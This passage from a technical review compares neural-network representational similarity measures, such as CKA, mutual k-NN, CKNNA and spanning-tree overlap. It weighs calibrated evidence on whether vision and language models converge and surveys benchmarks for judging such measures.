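Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to Huh and colleagues' evidence that vision and language models converge as they improve. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. The ratio of layer width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each pair of models they took the highest score over all layer pairs, as Huh and colleagues had done. They then computed the correlation between these scores and the language models' capability ranking, before and after calibration:

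| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cycle k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the pairs because shuffling takes a lot of computation. Video and language models showed the same contrast between RBF CKA and mutual k-NN. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods rather than a shared global geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses the same calibration but disputes that the agreement remaining after it is only local.

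Calibration removed much of the trend in CKA, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. This is a weak test, since it only rules out that the two models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that calibrated scores also have no ground-truth scale. They looked at trends within each measure because scores on different measures still aren't comparable.

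Debiased CKA already averages zero for shuffled inputs at any width, so calibration should have had little effect on it, yet its correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. When Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis within four families of language models, calibration changed the trend in debiased CKA by at most 0.06. They measured the trend against model size within a family rather than capability across families, which may explain part of the difference.

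### Calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues also argue that calibrating the maximum over layers can remove a real trend in ordinary CKA. The best-matching layers set the score, but the threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest null baseline, which may be different ones. Suppose the best match is 0.40 for a small model and 0.45 for a large one, and the best-matching layers have the same low baseline in both. If the highest baseline of any layer is 0.10 in the small model and 0.30 in the large one, the calibrated scores are about 0.33 and 0.21. The large model then looks less similar than the small one because of layers that didn't affect its original score.

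They found that the threshold did follow the highest baseline in all four families. The table shows the rank correlation between linear CKA and language-model size, averaged over the vision models:

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the Pythia family, the score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold rose by only 0.0063, so the upward trend remained. In the other three families, the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last ones, calibration did not change the sign of the CKA trend in any family. They conclude that the evidence does not settle whether global convergence occurs.

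Their explanation doesn't account for the LLaMA-1 result. They predicted that the trend would stay positive if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it fell to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families also had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

Even with the layers fixed, the direction of the trend depends on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before dividing each input's activations by their norm. With both steps, and after subtracting the average shuffled score, the trend at the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual k-NN. Without the clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92.

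## Should all pairs of inputs count, or only near neighbours?

Global measures such as linear CKA, RSA and Procrustes similarity count every pair of inputs, while local ones such as mutual k-NN count only near neighbours. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, mutual k-NN uses about 1% of the pairs CKA does.

In the previous section, calibration removed much of the upward trend in CKA between vision and language models, but hardly changed the trend in mutual k-NN. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. Two other groups disputed this in 2026. One argued that 10 neighbours out of 1,024 are not really local, and the other that CKA and mutual k-NN differ in more than which pairs of inputs they count.

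### CKNNA step by step

Huh and colleagues designed CKNNA as a link between CKA and mutual k-NN. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrix of each network and subtract from every entry the mean of its row. Call the results K̄ and L̄.
2. List the k nearest neighbours of each input i in each network, leaving out i itself. Set the mask α(i, j) to 1 if input j is on both lists, and to 0 otherwise.
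3. Multiply K̄ and L̄ entry by entry, and add up the products where the mask is 1:

Align(K, L) = Σᵢ Σⱼ α(i, j) K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ

4. Normalise by the same sum for each network compared with itself:

CKNNA = Align(K, L) / √(Align(K, K) × Align(L, L))

When a network is compared with itself, the mask includes all k neighbours of every input. Neighbours that the other network doesn't share therefore add to the denominator but not the numerator, which usually brings the score closer to zero.

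If we replace every product with 1, the numerator counts the shared neighbours and the denominator is nk, so the result is mutual k-NN. If we keep the products and let k grow until every other input is a neighbour, only the pairing of each input with itself separates CKNNA from linear CKA. For the four points X and Y, the scores are:

| Pairs counted | Mutual k-NN | CKNNA |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0 | 0 |
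| k = 2 | 1 | −1 |
| k = 3, all other inputs | 1 | 0.36 |
| All pairs, including each input with itself (linear CKA) | – | 0.62 |

At k = 2, the two measures give opposite results. The two nearest neighbours of (2, 1) are the same inputs in both networks, but their order is reversed. Their inner products with (2, 1) are 3 and −3 in X, and −5 and 5 in Y. Multiplying each neighbour's value in X by its value in Y gives −15 both times, so (2, 1) contributes −30 and the four inputs together give −120. The denominator is √(72 × 200) = 120, so CKNNA is −1.

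Gröger and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which applies the mask to the Gram matrices before centring them. For the four points at k = 3, it gives 0.23 instead of 0.36. A paper that reports CKNNA should therefore give the formula as well as k.

### Why Huh and colleagues preferred near neighbours

Huh and colleagues turned to mutual k-NN after they found only a very weak trend towards alignment with CKA, even among models of the same modality. This alone is a poor reason to change measures, because a weak trend may be the correct answer. They also argue that CKA is too strict a measure of alignment for their purpose, because it depends on exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and that may not matter.

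Distant pairs can contribute a lot to CKA. In the four-point example, the opposite corner contributes 65 to each row of the numerator, while the two nearer points contribute −15 each. An image search engine only needs the nearest matches to be right, so a measure for that use can ignore distant pairs.

Huh and colleagues tested the effect of scope by varying k in CKNNA on 1,024 image-caption pairs. For each k, they measured scores relative to the smallest model and divided them by their standard deviation. Alignment rose clearly as the models improved when k was small, but the trends were inconclusive when k was large. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every k on the same scale, so the results show how consistent each trend is but not how large.

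Gröger and colleagues found much less dependence on k with the same kind of data. The correlation between CKNNA and language-model capability was 0.87 at k = 10 and 0.84 at k = 100. For mutual k-NN, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.79 over the same range. Linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 before calibration, so this comparison did not show the weak trend that led Huh and colleagues to give up CKA.

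### Kernel width as another way to set the scope

An RBF kernel can also make CKA more local. Its bandwidth σ sets the distance at which two inputs stop counting as similar, whereas k sets how many neighbours each input has. With a fixed σ, an input in a crowded region may have hundreds of neighbours and an outlier none, while a fixed k gives both the same number, even if the outlier's neighbours are far away.

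Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, combine the two. One of their measures, kCKA, keeps only the k nearest neighbours of each input in an RBF kernel and sets the bandwidth σ to the median of the remaining distances. Another, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), gives each input its own bandwidth, chosen so that every row of the kernel matrix has the same sum.

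They tested these measures on 500 points arranged in five concentric rings, which they merged step by step into one. A good measure should give lower scores as more rings merge. CKA with σ set to the median distance failed to track the merging. The neighbour-based kCKA ranked the stages correctly only for small k, while MKA ranked them correctly for every k they tried.

Counting only near neighbours also protects against the weakness that Davari and colleagues found, where moving one group of inputs far away drives CKA towards zero. When Islam and colleagues moved one of two clusters away from the other, CKA fell as the distance grew, while kCKA and MKA settled at a high value because each point's neighbours stayed the same. They also found that CKA showed large blocks of similar layers in an image-recognition network, which Nguyen and colleagues had traced to a few dominant images, but the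 blocks faded or disappeared when only near neighbours counted.

Most of these tests count two representations as alike if their neighbourhoods match, so they favour local measures. If a later step in the network depends on how far apart the two clusters are, the fall in CKA is useful information.

### When the inputs fall into categories

A global score over many categories mostly reflects how networks arrange the categories, because few pairs of inputs come from the same one. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, only about 0.1% of pairs of photographs show the same kind of object. CKA also gives extra weight to directions with high variance. Suppose two networks share the positions of ten category centres, which vary along nine directions with eigenvalue 10. Within categories, inputs vary along 100 directions with eigenvalue 1 that are unrelated between the networks. The networks then share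 less than half their variance, but linear CKA is 900/(900 + 100), or 0.9.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real models. The study compared the vision model DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs with 12 language models on generated captions of those photographs. It used the agreement between pairs of vision models on the same photographs as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language reached 83–92% of that ceiling with linear CKA, but only 51–58% with RSA based on Spearman's correlation.

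They then kept only the leading principal directions of each representation. With three directions, which carried 80% of the weight in CKA, the RSA score was 0.75. Adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55. Each model's agreement with its own full representation kept rising as these directions were added, so they were not just noise.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the inputs within each category differently. Their figures by category make this less clear, because relative to the ceiling the models agree about as well within categories as between them. Within categories, RSA between vision and language reached 77–85% of the ceiling. Between category centres it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The result for the leading directions is stronger evidence that a high CKA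 can depend on a few broad distinctions.

### Are ten neighbours out of 1,024 local?

Mutual k-NN can reflect categories too if the inputs are sparse. Suppose two networks put inputs of the same category close together, but arrange them within the category in unrelated ways. With 100 equal categories and 1,000 inputs, each input has nine others in its category. At k = 9, those nine are its nearest neighbours in both networks, so the score is 1. With a million inputs, each category has 10,000 members, and the expected score at k = 9 falls to 0.0009. If k rises to 9,999, the score is 1 again.

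Koepke and colleagues argue that the evidence for local convergence has this problem, because 10 neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 inputs. They kept the same 1,024 image-caption pairs as queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections. At k = 10, mutual k-NN between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with the smallest collection to 0.008 with 15 million image-caption pairs. When they increased k in proportion to the collection, keeping it at 1%, the score stayed roughly constant.

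Enlarging the gallery from 1,024 to a million inputs raised the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2, and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA. With such close matches available, a query's nearest neighbours in the two models might differ even though both are sensible matches. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be another car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same model of car.

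The steady score at 1% is not strong evidence by itself, because mutual k-NN should settle at a fixed value for almost any two representations if the inputs come from the same population and k stays a fixed share of them. The comparison with pairs of vision models or pairs of language models is more informative. Their corresponding scores in the larger galleries were between 0.35 and 0.62. A larger gallery therefore doesn't have to destroy agreement among near neighbours, so the drop between vision and language shows a real difference at this finer scale.

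The remaining agreement is still far above chance. Two unrelated networks would share about 10 in every 15 million neighbours, so a score of 0.008 is roughly 12,000 times chance. With 1,024 inputs, the score was only 14 times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a large multiple of chance doesn't show convergence when fewer than 1% of neighbours match. Many of the matches in the large galleries were near-duplicate images that their filter had missed.

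With a million inputs and k = 10, stronger language models no longer matched DINOv2 better than weaker ones did, but the trend returned when k was 1% of the gallery. Koepke and colleagues therefore think that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found reflects the same broad agreement that CKA measures.

Poor captions could explain part of the drop, since text representations can't group cars by pose if the captions omit it. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with longer captions. Agreement measured by CKA and RSA rose at first but levelled off at 100–250 words, still below the agreement between vision models, so missing detail in short captions doesn't fully explain the drop.

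Unequal numbers of images and captions can also lower mutual k-NN. When Koepke and colleagues added several generated images for each caption, an image's nearest neighbour was often another image for the same caption, but the caption's nearest neighbour was still a caption for a different image. The score fell even when k was 1% of the gallery, although the models had not changed.

*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing k or the gallery also changes the scale of the score, which makes the values hard to compare. Schnaus and colleagues therefore kept the number of points fixed. They grouped images and captions into C clusters, then compared vision and language models on three sets of C points: the cluster centres, members of a single cluster, and random inputs. The models agreed most on the cluster centres, whether agreement was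 measured by CKA, mutual k-NN, or the triplet and quadruplet indices.

This supports the view that agreement is mainly coarse, though the design favours the cluster centres. Averaging many inputs removes noise, and Schnaus and colleagues formed the clusters from both representations jointly, which favours groups on which the models agree. In another test, they limited the range of cosine similarities in one network. Similarities between 0 and 0.6 accounted for most of the agreement, while differences among very close or very distant inputs added little. This fits Huh and colleagues' remark about unrelated things, but it also counts against comparing only the very nearest neighbours.

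### Membership, order and distance

Apart from scope, measures differ in how closely two networks must match on the pairs that count. Mutual k-NN requires only the same set of neighbours. Measures that compare ordered lists also require the same order, and CKNNA uses the sizes of the inner products. In the four-point example at k = 2, the two networks have the same neighbours in reverse order. Mutual k-NN is therefore 1, while the longest common subsequence gives 0.5 because it contains only one of the two neighbours.

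In the usual statistical sense, a measure is ordinal if it depends only on the order of the distances, not their sizes. Mutual k-NN is ordinal in this sense and CKA is not, though Huh and colleagues' table labels them the other way round. Squaring all the distances in a network, for example, leaves mutual k-NN unchanged because every input keeps the same neighbours.

RSA can compare distances by rank, using Spearman's correlation, or by value, using Pearson's. For the four points, squaring the distances leaves Spearman's correlation at 0.5 but raises Pearson's from 0.04 to 0.18. A rank-based measure is useful when two networks may stretch distances differently without changing their order. But if two neighbours at distances of 1.00 and 1.01 swap places, the ranks change as much as if the distances had been 1 and 10, so ranks among nearly equal distances can reflect noise.

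### Separating scope from strictness

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al.) argues that earlier comparisons between CKA and mutual k-NN changed two things at once. CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, while mutual k-NN is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours. If only one measure shows a trend, either difference could be the cause.

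Gröger and colleagues used CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which is local but still depends on distances, to try to separate these two properties. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were close to 1 and most calibrated scores were about 0. They took this as evidence that models agree on neighbours but not on local distances. But the kernel may simply have been too narrow. In Koepke and colleagues' smallest gallery, nearest neighbours in DINOv2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. If the activations have unit length, as in Huh and colleagues' procedure, that similarity gives a kernel value of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at this bandwidth. When almost every pair has a value near zero, both kernel matrices are close to the identity matrix, and the test can't detect whether the distances agree. At σ = 0.5, Gröger and colleagues found alignment, although its trend with model size flattened after calibration.

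You, Jang and colleagues designed four measures that vary scope and strictness separately:

| | Only relations must agree | Distances must agree too |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual k-NN | Mutual k-NN with distance weights |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap with distance weights |

A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with the smallest possible total length. To build one, go through the pairs of inputs from the closest to the most distant, and link each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. With n inputs, the tree has n − 1 links. The overlap is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common:

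spanning-tree overlap = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1)

For the four points, each tree has three links and the trees share two of them, so the overlap is 2/3. The overlap expected by chance is 2/n, which is 0.5 for four points and 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

To add distances, they first divide all distances in each network by the 90th percentile, which removes differences in overall scale. Each shared neighbour or link then receives a weight:

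w = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

The weight of a shared link is its smaller distance in the two networks divided by its larger one, raised to the power 1/τ. If a link is 10% longer in one network, its weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. The measures add up these weights instead of counting each shared link as 1.

You, Jang and colleagues applied the measures to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image-caption pairs, k = 10 and the same calibration as Gröger and colleagues. Without distance weights, all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both mutual k-NN and spanning-tree overlap, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97. The next table shows how the scores and trends changed as the weights became stricter. The trend is the average rank correlation between alignment and language-model size within a model family.

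| Distance agreement | Local score retained | Global score retained | Local trend | Global trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| τ = 1 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| τ = 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| τ = 0.01 | 6% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| τ = 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The scores have to fall as τ shrinks, since every mismatch is then penalised more heavily. The trends are better evidence because multiplying all scores by the same number would not change a rank correlation. The trends weakened at both the local and global scopes, so You, Jang and colleagues conclude that strictness matters more than scope. They found the two scopes clearly different only at the strictest settings. At τ = 0.0001, 90% of model pairs still scored significantly above chance on the local measure, compared with 40% on the global one.

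The trends with vision-model size were more robust. They were 0.76 locally and 0.89 globally without distance weights, and still 0.71 and 0.72 at τ = 0.1, where a 10% difference in distance cuts a link's weight by more than half. Larger vision models therefore match language models better on distances, at least when only moderate agreement is required. The strictest settings matter less in practice, because at τ = 0.0001 a difference of 0.01% reduces a weight to 0.37.

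The spanning tree is also less global than the study's design implies. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least half the links join nearest neighbours. This alone could explain much of the close correlation with mutual k-NN. You, Jang and colleagues acknowledge that individual links need not be long, and call the tree global because it connects the whole dataset. But if the data form two distant clusters, only one link crosses the gap, so moving the clusters farther apart hardly affects the score.

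Their results therefore show that the trend among mostly nearby inputs is weaker when distances must agree. They don't show whether models agree on the distances between far-apart inputs, which strongly influence CKA. Koepke and colleagues' objection also applies, because all these comparisons used about a thousand inputs. A test with millions of inputs could show whether the spanning-tree overlap falls at that scale, as mutual k-NN does.

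### Choosing and reporting k

A mutual k-NN score is hard to interpret without knowing k as a share of n, the number of inputs. When datasets of different sizes are compared at the same k, the differences in score reflect dataset size as well as differences between the models.

Schnaus and colleagues aligned 14 pairs of representations from several sciences without giving their method the correct matches, and found that mutual k-NN was a poorer guide than CKA to how well this worked. They measured error as the average share of candidates that ended up closer than the true match, which is 0.5 for random guesses. For gene activity and DNA accessibility in the same cells, the error was 0.21, although mutual k-NN was only 0.04. For cell images and gene activity under the same treatments, the error was 0.48, close to chance, although mutual k-NN was higher, at 0.18. CKA ranked the two pairs correctly,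 at 0.86 and 0.25. They suggest that mutual k-NN did worse because it is sensitive to how densely the inputs are sampled, and their datasets differed in size by two orders of magnitude.

The simplest remedy is to keep the inputs fixed, compute the score for several values of k, and plot it against k/n together with the chance level, k/(n − 1). If two networks agree when k is 10% of n but not when it is 0.1%, they share broad groups but not close neighbours. The score for a pair of models from the same modality is a useful ceiling at each k. For CKA with an RBF kernel, the equivalent is to vary σ as a fraction of the median distance and check that the kernel matrices aren't nearly the identity matrix.

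A study should test whether scope causes a difference by changing k while keeping the same rule for what must agree. It should test the effect of strictness by keeping the same pairs and changing the rule from membership to order or distance. Comparing mutual k-NN with CKNNA at the same k comes close to this second test, because both use the same neighbour lists. Comparing mutual k-NN with linear CKA changes both scope and strictness.

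Measuring similarity at very small values of k/n requires many queries as well as a large gallery. At k = 1 with 15 million inputs, Koepke and colleagues report a score of 0.001 from 1,024 queries, or about one matching neighbour.

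## How can one test whether a measure is any good?

Researchers can test a measure on cases where they know which of two pairs of representations should be more similar. The layer-matching test is one example. Later tests compare a measure's scores with the networks' behavior, how researchers trained them, or measurements that don't involve a network.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), borrowed two requirements from statistics. A measure should be sensitive, so that it responds to changes in a representation that alter what a network can do, and specific, so that it does not respond to changes that have no such effect.

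They began with BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units. To test specificity, they compared models that differed only in their random seeds. PWCCA failed, because it placed layer 7 of one model closer to every other layer of that model than to layer 7 of the other. Linear CKA placed the two layer 7s closer together than layers three apart in the same model. Procrustes distance did so only for layers four or five apart.

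One sensitivity test deleted principal components from a layer, smallest first, and tracked how well a linear classifier could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. A measure counted as sensitive to the deletion once the distance it gave between the original and reduced layers exceeded the distance it gave between networks trained from two different random seeds. For the last layer, the classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

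| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The four-point example gives the same order. If X loses its second coordinate, its similarity to the original is 0.97 under linear CKA, 0.89 under Procrustes and 0.67 under PWCCA, where the missing direction counts as a correlation of zero.

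Both tests rest on a guess about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues then measured function directly. From a set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For each of the others, they recorded its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. A good measure should give a high rank correlation between the two. The results for language models were:

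| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
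| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance ranked first only once, but it never ranked last. Its average of 0.58 was slightly above CKA's 0.56 and PWCCA's 0.54. On image networks, Procrustes and CKA scored about the same, at 0.30 and 0.31, and PWCCA could not be computed because there were fewer images than units.

The result in the fourth row led Ding and colleagues to reinterpret their first test. BERT models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed can score anywhere from 0 to nearly 60% on the misleading sentence pairs. Models whose scores differed more also tended to have more distant representations of ordinary sentences, so some of the sensitivity to seeds that had looked like a fault reflects real differences in behaviour. No measure did well in the last two rows, which Ding and colleagues offered as a challenge for future measures.

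### The ReSi benchmark

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison of 24 measures, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. They call the source of the right answer the "grounding" of similarity. Two of their six tests ground it in the predictions of ten networks that differ only in their random seeds. In one test, the similarity of a pair should fall as the gap in accuracy grows, and in the other, as the outputs for individual inputs diverge.

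The other four tests ground similarity by design. In three of them, the researchers trained groups of five networks in different ways and checked whether pairs from the same group scored higher than pairs from different groups. The groups differed in one of three respects:

- the share of random labels in the training data
- how reliably an artificial marker in the input gave away the label, which lets a network take a shortcut
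- how heavily the researchers altered the training inputs, a technique called augmentation.

The sixth test uses the layers of a single network, which should become less alike the farther apart they are.

The table gives results for BERT on film reviews, then for ResNet18, an image network. The group tests use the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same group scores above every pair from different groups. Random scores would give about 0.17 with five groups and 0.44 with two. The other tests use Spearman's correlation, with the sign set so that higher is better.

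| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | RSA | k-NN Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.23 / 0.06 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Output difference | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
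| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer distance | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure is best in every case. Across all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard version of k-NN did best for vision, and measures based on neighbours also did well on graphs. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT perfectly but hardly ordered those of ResNet18 at all.

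The accuracy test is the weakest of the six. Two networks that are both 90% accurate have an accuracy difference of zero, even though they may disagree on up to 20% of the inputs. For BERT, eight of the 24 measures had a statistically significant correlation with the accuracy difference, and six of those eight correlations had the wrong sign. The tests by design have a different weakness. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that researchers control how they train a network but can't fully control what it learns.

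In 2026, Khandaita and Gerken, in *From Layers to Networks*, reported higher scores on the two prediction tests, using measures based on random walks between inputs. If K is a centred Gram matrix, they turn it into a table of probabilities:

P = (1/n)11ᵀ + K / (n × largest absolute entry of K)

For X, a walk that starts at (2, 1) stays there with probability 0.5, moves to (2, −1) with probability 0.4 and to (−2, 1) with probability 0.1, and never moves to the opposite corner, (−2, −1). CKA between two tables of such probabilities equals ordinary CKA, because centring removes the constant term.

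Khandaita and Gerken's multi-scale CKA uses walks of several steps. Two steps correspond to P², which is proportional to K² after centring, so every eigenvalue is squared. This lowers the CKA between X and Y from 0.62 to 0.25. Longer walks therefore give high-variance directions even more influence than they have in linear CKA. In the benchmark, Khandaita and Gerken blended the multi-step score with the ordinary one.

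Their other method multiplies the tables P from several layers of one network, so that the score compares whole networks instead of single layers. This version of CKA scored 0.43 on accuracy differences in BERT, against −0.06 for ordinary CKA and 0.35 for the best earlier measure. A version based on distance correlation scored 0.74 on output differences in SmolLM2, a larger language model, against 0.57 for the best earlier measure. On the challenge tests of Ding and colleagues, the new CKA scored 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers, against earlier bests of 0.24 and 0.12.

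But the gains were uneven. In BERT, several older measures tracked output differences better than the new ones. On the accuracy test for vision, the new measures led on four network designs and lost on three. For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, all the new measures had negative correlations, while an older one reached 0.47.

Khandaita and Gerken also chose different layers for different tests. For BERT, they combined layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 to track accuracy, but only layers 11 and 12 to track outputs. They describe these selections as the most effective. The older measures used only the last hidden layer, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the choice of layers to the test.

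### Behaviour, model families and brain regions

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested how well eight similarity measures correlate with similarity in behaviour, using 19 vision networks of different designs, some untrained, and 20 image datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations and compared the classifiers' behaviour, such as which images each got right and which classes each confused. The mean correlation between a measure's scores and this behavioural similarity was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear regression and 0.22 for CCA.

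They also calculated how well each measure separates groups of networks:

d′ = (mean similarity within groups − mean similarity between groups) / typical standard deviation

Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained networks with a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear regression. Every behavioural measure also separated trained from untrained networks, with a d′ of at least 1.68, but none separated convolutional networks from transformers with a d′ above 0.61. A similarity measure could therefore correlate well with behaviour even if it did little more than separate trained from untrained networks. Bo and colleagues say that finer distinctions, such as those between seeds, have yet to be tested. Their results also depend on linear classifiers, and a sparser readout of the activations might favour other measures.

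A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, left out untrained networks. It grouped 35 vision networks, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs, into families by architecture and training method.

| Measure | What it may fit | d′ between families |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | nothing | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | nothing | 3.91 |
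| Soft matching | pairing of units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | rotation or reflection | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | any linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | linear maps on both sides | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | linear maps on both sides, after dropping small components | 1.02 |

Separation falls as the permitted map becomes more flexible. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the order of soft matching, Procrustes and regression, because the researchers scored all three on images they had not used for fitting. They found a similar pattern in brain scans of four people who viewed 1,000 photographs. In that test, a good measure should match the same visual region across people and tell different regions apart. They left CCA out of this comparison because the scans had too many measurement points for the number of images.

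A measure can do well on this test by detecting differences between networks that hardly show in their behaviour. Bo and colleagues found that soft matching separated architectures best, while their behavioural measures barely separated them. That ability is useful to a researcher who wants to know how a network was built, but less useful to one who wants to predict its errors.

The follow-up also combined all the measures by similarity network fusion, a method from genetics. For each measure, the method builds a graph in which each network has strong links to its five most similar networks. It then repeatedly updates each graph with the average of the others, passing similarity along the strong links, and averages the resulting graphs. The fused scores reached a d′ of 12.42 for model families and 21.45 for brain regions, about three and five times that of the best single measure. They also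 grouped self-supervised networks together even when their architectures differed. Simply averaging the measures did not produce these improvements.

But passing similarity along links pulls the members of a cluster together even without any new information. Neither the single measures nor the plain average went through this step, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from combining measures. A fused score also can't show which property two networks share, and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* still recommends the individual measures for that.

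### A reference measured outside the networks

Khaous and Wisniewski object that tests of this kind vary the measure but keep the inputs fixed. Their own test compares models with a layout of vowels that phoneticians derive from two resonances of the vocal tract, so the distances in the layout don't depend on any of the models. With RSA, the median match to this layout was 0.90 for pretrained speech and audio models, 0.85 for plain spectral features, 0.50 for untrained networks and 0.33 for a model trained on images.

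Checking against a known layout can show that a conclusion is wrong, whereas a disagreement between two measures shows only that they differ. RSA, CKA and Procrustes all ranked the pretrained models above the spectral features. The ranking of models also stayed the same when Khaous and Wisniewski changed which vowels they compared, but the ranking of languages did not. The layout is only one property of speech, so a low score doesn't mean that a model represents speech poorly in general.

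### The same function with different representations

Networks that behave alike need not have similar representations, although tests grounded in predictions assume that they should. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proved this for networks with two linear layers. The second layer can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden representation, so the representation can change while the output stays the same. In one example, the network placed items correctly in a hierarchy while their hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant. Networks with identical hidden activations can also compute different functions, because their second layers can differ.

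Some constraints tie the representation to the task. Suppose a two-layer network must multiply one input direction by 4. Multiplying by 2 in each layer gives a total squared weight of 2² + 2² = 8, while multiplying by 4 and then by 1 gives 4² + 1² = 17. If the total squared weight is minimised, the task and its inputs fix the hidden Gram matrix, so the representation can vary only by rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues found that neither good generalisation nor robustness to noisy inputs imposes such a constraint, but robustness to noise in the weights does. Their simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same pattern.

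A measure can correctly report a difference between two networks with identical outputs, but a test based on the networks' predictions would count this against it. Such tests assess how well a measure stands in for behaviour rather than how accurately it describes representations. Bo and colleagues likewise say that a valid measure need not mirror behaviour exactly.

### The same score with different mechanisms

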